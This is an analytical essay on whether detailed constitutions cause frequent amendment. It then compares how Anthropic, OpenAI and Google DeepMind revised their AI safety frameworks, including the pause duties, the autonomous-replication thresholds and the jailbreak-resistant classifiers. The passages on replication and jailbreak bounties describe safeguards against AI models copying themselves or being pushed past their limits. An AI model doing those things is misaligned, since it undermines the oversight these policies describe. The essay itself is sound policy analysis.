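People who favor general principles assume that details go out of date and that the text then has to be amended. Long constitutions have more amendments than short ones, both among US states and among countries. But frequent amendment can also make a constitution long, and some political cultures may produce both long constitutions and frequent amendments. Leaving out detail reduces the need for amendments only if the detail causes them.

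### Lutz's equation

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), Donald Lutz examined every amendment to the 50 state constitutions since 1776, then checked the patterns he found against 32 national constitutions. He compared each constitution's length in words with its amendment rate and the difficulty of its amendment procedure.

Difficulty was the hardest of the three to measure. *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon and Holden, 2011) reports that Lutz scored 70 possible requirements for difficulty, covering the majority needed in the legislature, whether it had to vote twice, and whether there had to be a referendum. Approval by two houses, for instance, counted as twice as hard as approval by one.

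His equation predicts that a constitution's amendment rate rises with its length and falls with its difficulty score. The predictions came close to the actual rates in the national constitutions.

The scores are somewhat arbitrary, since a second house adds little difficulty if the same party controls both. Dixon and Holden avoided this problem by only ranking the states from easiest to hardest. A more serious limitation is that Lutz's equation would fit just as well if frequent amendment had made the constitutions long, so a good fit does not establish the direction of causation.

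### California, Alaska and Colorado

California's constitution has 76,930 words, and the state has adopted 542 amendments since 1879, or 3.7 a year. Alaska's has 13,479 words and has had 29 amendments since 1959, or 0.44 a year. These figures come from Wake Forest University's *Number and length of state constitutions and proposed and adopted amendments*, a table updated after the 2024 election.

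California amends its constitution more than eight times as often as Alaska, but its constitution is also nearly six times as long, so there is more to amend. For every 10,000 words, California adopts 0.48 amendments a year, about one and a half times Alaska's 0.33.

| Constitution | Words | Amendments | In force since | Amendments a year | Amendments a year per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
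| California | 76,930 | 542 | 1879 | 3.7 | 0.48 |
| Alaska | 13,479 | 29 | 1959 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Colorado | 84,239 | 174 | 1876 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| South Carolina | 27,421 | 503 | 1896 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| United States | 7,762 | 27 | 1789 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Colorado amends its constitution ten times as often as the United States amends the federal one, but the two rates are almost the same per word. This is surprising, because Colorado's voters can propose amendments themselves and the federal procedure is notoriously hard. Length does not explain every difference, however, since South Carolina's constitution is about a third as long as Colorado's and has nearly three times as many amendments.

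Comparing groups of states is safer than comparing pairs. Leaving out Alabama, the ten longest state constitutions average about 74,000 words and 2.1 amendments a year, while the ten shortest average about 12,000 words and 0.46 amendments a year. The long ones are about six times as long and are amended four to five times as often, so amendment rates increase roughly in proportion to length.

Alabama has to be left out because its count restarted when a new constitution, which voters approved in 2022, took effect in January 2023. The table lists only 18 amendments since then, so the state with by far the longest constitution (373,000 words) appears to be among those that amend least, even though it adopts about nine amendments a year.

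The other figures are also less exact than they look. Ballotpedia's *Number of state constitutional amendments in each state* (2024) counts 524 amendments in California instead of 542, and 410 in South Carolina instead of 503. Word counts can also be out of date. The Wake Forest table gives Texas 92,345 words, the same figure as Capitol Ideas' *20 Under 40 Leadership Award Recipients* (2020), although Texans approved 13 amendments in 2023 alone. These errors are too small to remove the link with length. The latest results also change little, since Wake Forest University's *State Constitutional Amendments Proposed and Approved in 2025* (2026) lists one new amendment in California and none in Alaska or Colorado.

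### Amendments that make a text longer

Dividing by length makes sense only if the length came before the amendments. According to Ballotpedia's *Votes in seven states decided on 26 constitutional amendments this year* (2025), amendments made the Texas constitution 4,265 words longer in 2025. The 17 amendments added an average of about 250 words each, after deletions.

Amendments alone could account for the difference in length between California's and Alaska's constitutions. If both had started at 9,900 words and every amendment had added 124, Alaska's 29 amendments would have brought its text to about 13,500 words and California's 542 would have brought its text to about 77,100, almost exactly the lengths in the table. In this hypothetical case, detail has no effect on the amendment rate, and California's constitution is long only because Californians amended it often for other reasons.

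The real histories were messier, but totals like these cannot rule the story out. They also fit two other explanations. Drafters may include more detail when they know their successors can easily change it, so that an easy amendment procedure leads to both long texts and many amendments. Or something else may cause both, such as a public that distrusts its officials or a government with many responsibilities. Dinan (2025), in *Teaching about State Constitutions*, attributes the length of state constitutions partly to the states' responsibility for providing schools, setting up local governments and chartering corporations.

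### Clauses that force an amendment

Individual amendments sometimes show the cause more clearly than statistics do. In November 2025, New Yorkers voted on an amendment about the use of 323 acres of forest land, Texans on one about a tax exemption for border counties, and Washingtonians on one about how the state could invest a single fund (HeinOnline, 2025). Legislatures elsewhere settle such matters by ordinary law. These states needed amendments only because their constitutions contained clauses that prevented this.

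Brazil's constitution has about 68,000 words, and an amendment must win three-fifths of both chambers twice. Brazil nevertheless adopted 62 amendments in the constitution's first twenty years. The political scientists Couto and Arantes found that about 30 per cent of the constitution's provisions concerned policy, which means that a president who wants to change a policy often has to amend the constitution first. They also found that the executive had sponsored most of the amendments in order to carry out public policy.

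Detail did cause amendment in these cases, but the detail was not necessarily obsolete. New York's forest clause may be working as its drafters intended if it makes the state ask the voters before building on protected land. This fits Versteeg and Zackin's view that frequent amendment can be a deliberate way to control a government.

Other amendments in 2025 had nothing to do with existing detail. Texas, for example, amended its bill of rights to include parents' right to direct their children's upbringing, though no clause had prevented parents from doing so. To count the amendments that detail caused, one would first have to separate these two kinds.

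### What the statistics can separate

The idea that easy amendment procedures invite detail has little support within the American states or across democracies. If it were right, longer constitutions would tend to have easier amendment rules. Adam Brown found no such relationship among the states, and Tsebelis found none among democracies (*Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, 2025). The contrast between the federal and state constitutions fits the idea, but that is one comparison, and the two levels of government differ in many other ways.

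Amendment rules themselves seem to matter. Dixon and Holden followed 41 states year by year from the adoption of their constitutions, for a total of 4,372 observations. States adopted an average of 1.8 amendments a year. Compared with a simple majority in the legislature, a 60 per cent requirement was associated with 0.6 fewer amendments a year and a two-thirds requirement with 0.24 fewer. Two-thirds is harder to reach than 60 per cent, so other differences between states must explain part of this pattern. A larger lower house was also associated with fewer amendments, perhaps because more members have to agree.

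Dixon and Holden also found that longer constitutions had more amendments. But they lacked yearly word counts, so they used each constitution's current length for all earlier years. A text that grew from 20,000 words to 80,000 through amendment would count as having had 80,000 from the start. They therefore could not separate the effect of length on amendment from the effect of amendment on length.

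Brown deals with this better in *The Dead Hand's Grip*. He measured the length of every state constitution except Alabama's every two years over two decades, and he concludes that specificity makes states amend more often. He also found that earlier length helped to predict four other outcomes (income per person, unemployment, inequality and the adoption of new policies), while those outcomes did not help to predict later length. This pattern, which economists call Granger causality, is stronger evidence than a simple correlation. But a third factor could still drive both length and the outcomes, and the four outcomes do not include amendments.

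Tsebelis offers some evidence against the idea that amendments make constitutions long. In a comparison of 99 democracies, the number of amendments did not help explain a constitution's length once he controlled for its age, its average number of words per subject and a few other features. This is a weak test, because an amendment that adds 300 words on taxation also raises the number of words per subject. By holding that number constant, he removed much of the effect he was looking for.

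Detail probably causes some amendments, and amendments certainly add some of the detail. How much each effect contributes to the link between them is still unclear. Comparing a constitution's length at adoption with its later amendment rate would help, because later amendments cannot affect the original length. Even then, a distrustful public could have caused both the original length and the later amendments.

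### Hard to amend, but often amended

In *A Long Constitution is a (Positively) Bad Constitution*, Tsebelis and Nardi (2016) reported that among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, countries with longer constitutions amended them more often, even though their amendment rules were stricter. People go through a difficult procedure only if they badly want a change, so Tsebelis and Nardi inferred that long constitutions must contain clauses that seriously harm large majorities. One of their examples is Greece, whose constitution prohibits privatising universities. As they explain in *When more is less*, such a clause can lock a government into a policy that other countries could change by ordinary law.

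The statistical result has weakened since the article first appeared online in 2014. A correction by Tsebelis and Nardi (2015) replaced its mistaken main figure, which plots length against a combined score for strict rules and frequent amendment. The chance of finding so strong a link by luck was below 0.1 per cent in the original figure and 1.1 per cent in the corrected one, which is based on 30 countries.

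Tsebelis's 2025 chapter uses a better measure of how strict amendment rules are. He estimates how often a country would amend its constitution under those rules, subtracts this from how often it actually does, and calls the difference "time inconsistency". Among 100 democracies, it rises with the length of the constitution, but length explains only 8 per cent of the variation. Among the 33 OECD members, the relationship is not statistically significant. The separate finding that longer constitutions have stricter amendment rules has not held up either.

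Other factors can also lead a country to amend more often than its rules suggest. Mexico's parties have formed coalitions so broad that they can pass amendments as easily as ordinary laws. Frequent amendment there is therefore little evidence of how badly anyone needed the changes. Tsebelis recognises the Mexican case but still considers long constitutions a poor design, and he advises people who revise them to delete restrictive clauses instead of replacing them.

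He also points out that countries with longer constitutions are poorer and more corrupt. The link with income almost disappears once he allows for corruption. Corruption and length could be connected in either direction, since special interests may write privileges into a constitution, or honest drafters may add detail to keep special interests out.

### Amendment culture

India and Spain have similarly easy amendment rules, yet India amends its constitution more than ten times as often. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, attribute such differences to "amendment culture", a shared attitude about whether amending the constitution is desirable. People in some countries treat the text as sacred, while those in others see it as something to keep up to date.

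They had no surveys of these attitudes, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. This rate was a better predictor of how often the country amended its current constitution than the formal rules were. Length, one of the other factors they took into account, had no clear effect of its own.

Their measure has drawn heavy criticism. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, object that it reduces a country's history and politics to a single number. A country with no previous constitution gets a zero. They also argue that culture and amendment affect each other, since people who see frequent amendments may come to regard them as normal.

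The amendment rate under the previous constitution may also reflect something other than culture. Most democracies that replace their constitutions keep the same amendment rules, so those rules could explain a similar rate before and after. The level of detail could also explain it if the old and new texts are equally detailed. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, attributes the finding that rules do not matter to badly chosen variables and methods.

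Researchers have since used surveys that come closer to measuring attitudes. In data from 57 democracies, countries amend their constitutions more often if their citizens trust political institutions and are politically active, for example by signing petitions. Countries with stricter amendment rules still amend less often, and both results hold after allowing for the constitution's length. Trust and activism can help reformers build the broad support an amendment needs, though they are not the same as a wish to amend the constitution. Culture and amendment rules therefore both appear to matter.

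The number of amendments can depend heavily on things other than a constitution's length and age. Alaska and Hawaii both joined the union in 1959. Hawaii's constitution is 1.6 times as long as Alaska's but has four times as many amendments. Alaska's voters are not especially hostile to change, since they have approved 29 of the 43 amendments put to them, but Hawaii's have voted on 142. Alaska has not adopted an amendment since 2004.

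The federal record also fits poorly with the idea that length drives amendment. The Constitution has grown with every amendment, but the pace of amendment has slowed. In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, Richard Albert counts fifteen amendments in the first third of its history and seven in the second, leaving five for the last. But Dinan (2026) points out in *State constitutional amendment processes and development of state declarations of rights* that federal rights still develop through Supreme Court decisions. Counting amendments therefore makes short texts look more stable than they are.

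### Do specific constitutions live longer?

A constitution that needs many amendments might still outlast one that needs few. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied how long national constitutions last before countries replace them. They argued that drafters can make a constitution more likely to last by making it specific, easy enough to amend, and open to many groups.

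Exact clauses make breaches hard to deny, and groups that bargained for a particular clause have a reason to defend the whole text. On this view, detail and amendment work together, because a country that can correct an outdated clause does not have to replace the whole constitution.

The evidence on specificity is less reliable than the reasoning. The dataset that grew out of this work measures a constitution's scope by the number of selected subjects it covers, and its detail by the average number of words on each. Words per subject is a better measure than total length, but it still counts a vague paragraph as more specific than a short sentence with a number in it. Contiades and Fotiadou note that the legal scholars Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin criticised the step from the idea of specificity to a precise indicator of it. Reverse causation can arise here too. A constitution that survives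 for a century has more time to be amended, so old constitutions may be detailed partly because they have survived.

### From constitutions to company policies

New York's forest clause is a closer parallel to a detailed safety framework than any of the statistics. If a company's framework named Biology Test 3 and that test became useless, the company would have to amend the framework, ignore it or keep running the test. If the framework required only "suitable tests", the company would still have to choose a new test but would not need an amendment, and outsiders might never hear about the change.

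Revisions can lengthen a company's policy just as they lengthen a constitution, so the length of the latest version is no evidence that detail caused the earlier revisions. Comparing each version with the one before, to look for a clause that made the change necessary, is more useful. Counting versions can also mislead, because a company can put a dozen changes into one new version, or replace the whole document and start again, as Alabama did.

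State amendment rates do not apply to Anthropic's policy. At California's rate, a 10,000-word text would be amended about once every two years, but Anthropic's policy went from its first version to version 3.4 in less than three years. AI changes faster than most of what state constitutions regulate, and Anthropic does not need voters' approval. A comparison with California cannot show which difference matters more, because both are present at once.

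Tsebelis and Nardi's inference fails for the same reason. They assume that a country would not go through a hard amendment procedure without a strong reason, but a company that can rewrite its policy in an afternoon may do so to replace an obsolete test, correct a typing error or escape a limit that has become expensive.

Amendment culture may matter more for companies than for countries, because little besides other people's expectations stops a company from changing its policy. But the first safety frameworks had no predecessors, so every developer would start with a score of zero on Ginsburg and Melton's measure of amendment culture.

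## What changed and what lasted in developers' safety policies

Anthropic has documented the revisions of its safety framework unusually well. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that covers all nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026, and gives reasons for most of the changes. Version 3.4 still seems to have been current on 12 November 2026, because *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the latest entry on the company's policy page was then its August risk report.

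### Nine versions in under three years

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before. ASL-2 covered the models the company had at the time, and ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced many exact rules about testing with more general ones. Two smaller updates in the spring of 2025 added capability thresholds and narrowed a security requirement. Version 3.0 rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and four smaller revisions followed in the next four and a half months.

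The table sorts the main provisions by type.

| Provision | Type | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests every three months | Technical detail | Interval doubled in 2.0 |
| Sixfold safety buffer | Technical detail | Dropped in 2.0 |
| 1 per cent of compute for drawing out a model's abilities | Technical detail | Dropped in 2.0 |
| Tests named in advance | Technical detail | Dropped in 2.0 |
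| Threshold for autonomous replication | Technical detail | Reduced to a prompt for more tests in 2.0 |
| Lists of safeguards for future levels | Technical detail | Promise to define the next level's tests dropped in 2.1, lists abandoned in 3.0 |
| ASL-3 protections | Technical detail | Made less prescriptive in 2.0, narrowed in 2.2, then kept |
| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | General duty | Kept until 3.0, then removed |
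| Responsible Scaling Officer | Procedure | Kept, with more duties from 2.0 |
| Reporting of noncompliance | Procedure | Kept, with more channels from 2026 |
| Board approval of changes to the policy | Procedure | Kept |
| Board approval of tests | Procedure | Dropped in 2.0 |
| Public changelog | Procedure | Kept |
| Outside review of Risk Reports | Procedure | Added in 3.0, strengthened in 3.2 |

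Detail does not seem to have been the main cause of amendment. Version 1.0, the most detailed version, went almost thirteen months without an amendment, while Anthropic amended the more general version 3.0 after five weeks and then three more times. The changelog lists about thirteen substantive changes in those four revisions. Nine concern procedures, three concern the definitions of capability thresholds, and one confirms that the company may pause when the policy does not require it. Anthropic made the first of the four revisions after readers pointed out unclear wording in version 3.0.

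The low amendment rate in the first year is also less impressive than it looks. Version 1.0 named some placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. In 2024 Anthropic used better tasks without amending the policy, although it later acknowledged that one reading of the text required an amendment. The useless Biology Test 3 was a similar case. A company that can set a rule aside does not need to amend it, so a low amendment rate may hide departures from the text.

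### Why the technical details went

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its safety policy, it reviewed its own compliance and found that it had completed its latest tests three days late. Version 1.0 required thorough tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model, and the new version allowed six. The company said the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality and left too little time to improve testing methods. A week's grace would have covered the delay, but Anthropic's complaint was about the staff time that frequent testing took. Changes in the technology had not made the three-month interval obsolete, and if anything, faster progress in AI calls for more frequent tests.

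The sixfold buffer had a different fault. Anthropic also had to test a model whenever its effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below a dangerous level. A model that barely passed could then grow sixfold before becoming dangerous, and the next test would come after fourfold growth, which left a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. With a threefold buffer, a model could have passed one test and become dangerous before the next.

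A safety buffer only works if testers can tell how far a model is from danger. Anthropic could not, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, relying instead on past observations and rough predictions. In version 2.0 of its policy, it described the buffer as an aspiration that the science of evaluation could not yet support. Nobody had known how to apply the number even when Anthropic published it, so the problem was not that it had gone out of date.

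The threshold for autonomous replication was also doubtful from the start. Version 1.0 required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed certain abilities to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It concluded that these abilities, at the level it had picked, did not call for ASL-3. From version 2.0, they prompted only further tests and quicker preparation of stronger safeguards.

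Two details went out of date, as critics of detailed texts predict. One was the requirement to spend 1 per cent of compute on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Anthropic found that such methods can become outdated as research advances, and version 2.0 instead required testers to match the effort expected of real attackers. The old figure was also a poor measure of elicitation, because a developer could spend the full 1 per cent and still omit basic techniques. The company's review found that some tests had not let the model reason step by step or taken the best of several answers.

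Anthropic also replaced its list of tests named in advance. It objected that fixed tests could miss new risks, or could set off an alarm well before a model reached the level of real concern. Its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical. From version 2.0 of its policy, the company had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold.

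In one respect this general requirement was stricter than the rule it replaced. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could make the case that the model had not. Anthropic later reported that it had been unsure whether some models had crossed thresholds and had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Under a fixed test, a model that scored just below the cutoff would not have needed those safeguards.

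Anthropic abandoned its plans for future safety levels more slowly. Version 1.0 committed the company to writing the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below. Version 2.1 dropped this commitment in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, so defining the levels one at a time added complexity for little benefit. That objection was about drafting, but by version 3.0 Anthropic also faced the difficulty of protecting models against theft by states. It cited a RAND report that considered the strongest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The company also decided that any list of controls for future models was too rigid.

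The hardest change to classify came in May 2025, when version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill and access to steal a model. Anthropic said it did this because the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning is plausible, and the old footnote may have been badly drafted. But the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, since the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model eight days later.

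All these reasons come from Anthropic, which has an incentive to call a rule outdated rather than inconvenient. The direction of the changes provides a partial check. If the numbers had only fallen behind the technology, some should have turned out to be too lax, but every change to the first six details in the table gave Anthropic more discretion. However, Anthropic also voluntarily added thresholds. Version 2.0 introduced one for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and version 2.1 added another for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

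### The duty to hold back

The general duty survived the first revisions much better than the numbers did, but it was later removed. Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not keep up with the matching safety requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, removed most of the testing figures but restated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 repeated that commitment word for word. At the end of 2025 the texts still strongly supported the view that general duties outlast details, but version 3.0 then removed the duty, 29 months after version 1.0 introduced it.

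The duty had always had exceptions, which broadened over time. A footnote in version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In version 2, the exception covered ordinary competitors. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise it to remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

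Version 2.2 was also flexible about timing. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. It did not automatically have to withdraw a model that crossed the threshold unexpectedly.

Version 3 reversed the default. An appendix now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about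 to, can make the same kind of argument, it must match their safeguards and delay until it does.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Safeguards required | Delay required while the lead lasts |
| All have strong safeguards | Safeguards required | Delay required until Anthropic matches them |
| Some have weak safeguards and pose a serious risk | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
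| It cannot tell | Safeguards required | No duty to delay |

The last row matters most, because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Under version 2.2, the duty stayed in force unless Anthropic had the evidence against competitors that the exception required. Under version 3.4, the duty itself applies only if Anthropic has evidence about competitors. Without it, the company is free to continue, though the policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

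Anthropic said, as Karnofsky does, that it made the change because a developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen and described the change as preparation for it. It also mentioned slow government action and its own difficulty in telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about whether those reasons justified the revision.

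Anthropic also considered keeping the duty and defining the safeguards for ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. If it had done this, the duty would still be in the text and would count as a success in any comparison of versions, although it would require very little. The survival of general wording is therefore weaker evidence than its removal.

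Parts of the old duty remain in weaker forms. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, whereas under the old policy it promised to keep risks below an acceptable level whatever the benefits. Amodei also wrote in November 2026, outside the policy, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

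The company has also held back without a duty to do so. In the same month, it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei hopes to "formalize over time" the voluntary steps he announced. If Anthropic does so, a duty to hold back may return to the text, based on steps the company has already tried.

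### Specific protections that survived

The removal of the general duty is the strongest evidence in the policy's history against the idea that general duties outlast details, because version 3.0 kept many details. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers "at least as robust" as its first generation, controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and a set of security measures. The company may change the specifics if the result is at least as robust.

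The capability threshold behind these protections also barely changed. In both version 2.2 and version 3.4, the threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and use them. The later version drops nuclear and radiological weapons and adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The wording never specified a test or a score, so Anthropic could replace its biology tests repeatedly without changing the threshold.

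ASL-3 had also become less exact before it was tested in practice. Version 1.0 listed specific technical and operational safeguards. Version 2.0 instead described what the safeguards had to achieve, such as resisting persistent attempts at misuse and protecting model weights from attackers other than states. The provision that lasted was therefore between a detailed rule and a general principle. It was far more definite than a promise to keep risk acceptable, but it left the choice of methods open.

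The difficulty of keeping each promise seems to explain the difference between the two outcomes better than its wording does, because maintaining something that already works is easier than building something unknown. When Anthropic wrote version 3.0, it had been running its ASL-3 protections for nine months and had found them manageable, so it could promise to keep them without making a forecast. The duty to hold back also applied to future models, whose safeguards nobody had designed, and it might have forced the company to stop.

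The protections lost some of their force. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, they were a condition for releasing certain models. In version 3.4, they are part of the company's plan. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard but makes no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. A provision's content can thus survive while its status changes from a condition to an intention.

Some of the newest details are meant to be temporary. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October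 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. In April it had also replaced a goal of launching ambitious security research projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

The removed goals, which had dates and methods of measurement, served their purpose and were replaced, so their removal doesn't count against specific wording. Anthropic's policy also includes a general principle about such changes. The company will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve it, and it keeps an archive of former goals so that readers can check.

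### Procedures that were kept, strengthened or loosened

The basic procedures for overseeing and amending the policy have lasted from the beginning. A Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees the policy. Version 2.0 expanded the job to include approving decisions on training and release, reviewing major contracts and interpreting the policy in doubtful cases. The chief executive and this officer propose changes to the text, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version and record how it differs from the last. Without this changelog, readers could not follow how the other provisions have changed. The company has begun to repeat the information elsewhere, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

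Anthropic strengthened several procedures. Under version 2.2, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which was awkward if the officer was the one suspected. Under version 3.4, they can go to more than one person, including an executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member must be among the recipients if the complaint is about the officer's own conduct. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports. Staff can also ask informally whether something would breach the policy, under rules the company introduced internally in February 2026 and published in March.

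Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and powers over outside review. Both the board and the Trust must now approve a Risk Report if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar dangers. This approval requirement replaces part of the old duty. Anthropic may continue with a risky model because others are doing the same, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer cannot make that decision on their own.

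Other changes loosened procedures. When version 2.0 dropped the tests named in advance, it also removed a check on management, because the board no longer had tests to approve. Version 3.0 replaced the reports on capabilities and safeguards, which version 2.0 had introduced, with Risk Reports every three to six months. These are broader but do not accompany each new release. Anthropic must still publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

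Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share an unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. The revision also requires Anthropic to disclose publicly, in general terms, whenever it redacts something from the published report.

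Procedures also contain numbers, which change like any others. Version 3.4 lets a Risk Report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff do not have to add last-minute developments. Since February 2026, Anthropic has adjusted procedural steps like this more often than it has changed thresholds, but it has kept the offices and the reporting duties.

Most of these procedures burden the company little compared with a pause, and none of them forbids a release, so Anthropic has had no strong reason to remove them. Their survival therefore does not show that procedures are durable by nature. The board's approval of individual tests interfered with daily work and lasted only until the first revision. The rule on publication gives outsiders no time to object, since Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

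### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The trial version scored each of four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous models) as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if every score was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if every score was high or lower. It planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

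The 2025 version, published sixteen months later, dropped much of this detail. It kept only the two upper levels and removed the compute interval. It no longer tracked persuasion, which OpenAI decided to handle through other policies. Autonomous replication became a subject for further research instead of a trigger for safeguards.

The general duty remained, in a new form. Before release, a model with "high" capability needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with "critical" capability needed them during development as well. But OpenAI added an exception under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews the evidence and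 advises OpenAI's leadership, remained part of the process.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the first version, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. The February 2025 version said only that the company would test its most powerful models regularly. It also dropped the threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, and said that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

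Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all gave up or lengthened their exact testing intervals, and all three demoted or dropped their thresholds for autonomous replication. Their general duties lasted longer but came to depend on what competitors did. Anthropic extended its exception to cover competitors in version 2, Google DeepMind added its warning in February 2025, and OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. The panel cited by Axios found that by July 2026 all three had weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause.

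OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Both companies were watching the same technology, so at least one of these opposite changes must have been due more to a company's judgment or priorities than to developments in AI.

### A small and young sample

These three histories are connected because the companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read one another's frameworks and face the same competitors. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's latest revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. When three developers drop a threshold for autonomous replication within seven months, they may have reached the same conclusion separately, or two of them may have followed the first.

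The period is also short. As an invented example, if each procedure in a safety policy had a one in four chance of being abolished each year, it would have a 0.75³ = 42 per cent chance of lasting three years. If four procedures faced this risk separately, the chance that all four would last would be 0.42⁴, or about 3 per cent, so their survival would be good evidence that the yearly risk is lower than one in four. But one company decides whether to keep all four, usually in the same revision. If it always keeps or abolishes them together, the chance that all four last three years is 42 per cent, and their survival is unsurprising.

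The evidence on general duties is thinner still. In Anthropic's case, it consists mainly of one duty that the company removed once. The result also depends on how one counts, since the changes to testing in version 2.0 could be five failures of detailed rules or a single decision to write less prescriptive ones. General duties lasted longer, with the commitment to hold back staying in the policy for 29 months and most of the original testing rules for about 13. But the ASL-3 protections did better than the duty they were written to serve if the measure is what was still in the policy in July 2026.

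## Whether a developer can tell that a threshold has been crossed

A company with a precise threshold still has to find out whether its models have reached it. Anthropic hardly changed the wording of its main threshold for biological weapons between 2025 and 2026, but models became too capable for its tests to show whether they had reached it. Anthropic also had trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research. It revised the definition three times in 2026, and an outside evaluator then questioned whether the company had already crossed the threshold.

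### Biological weapons

While models did badly on quick tests of biological knowledge, such as questions about laboratory methods, Anthropic could argue that the models would be of little use to an attacker. When it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic said its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. This left the company in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". It could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either, because a novice with good advice may still fail at the laboratory bench.

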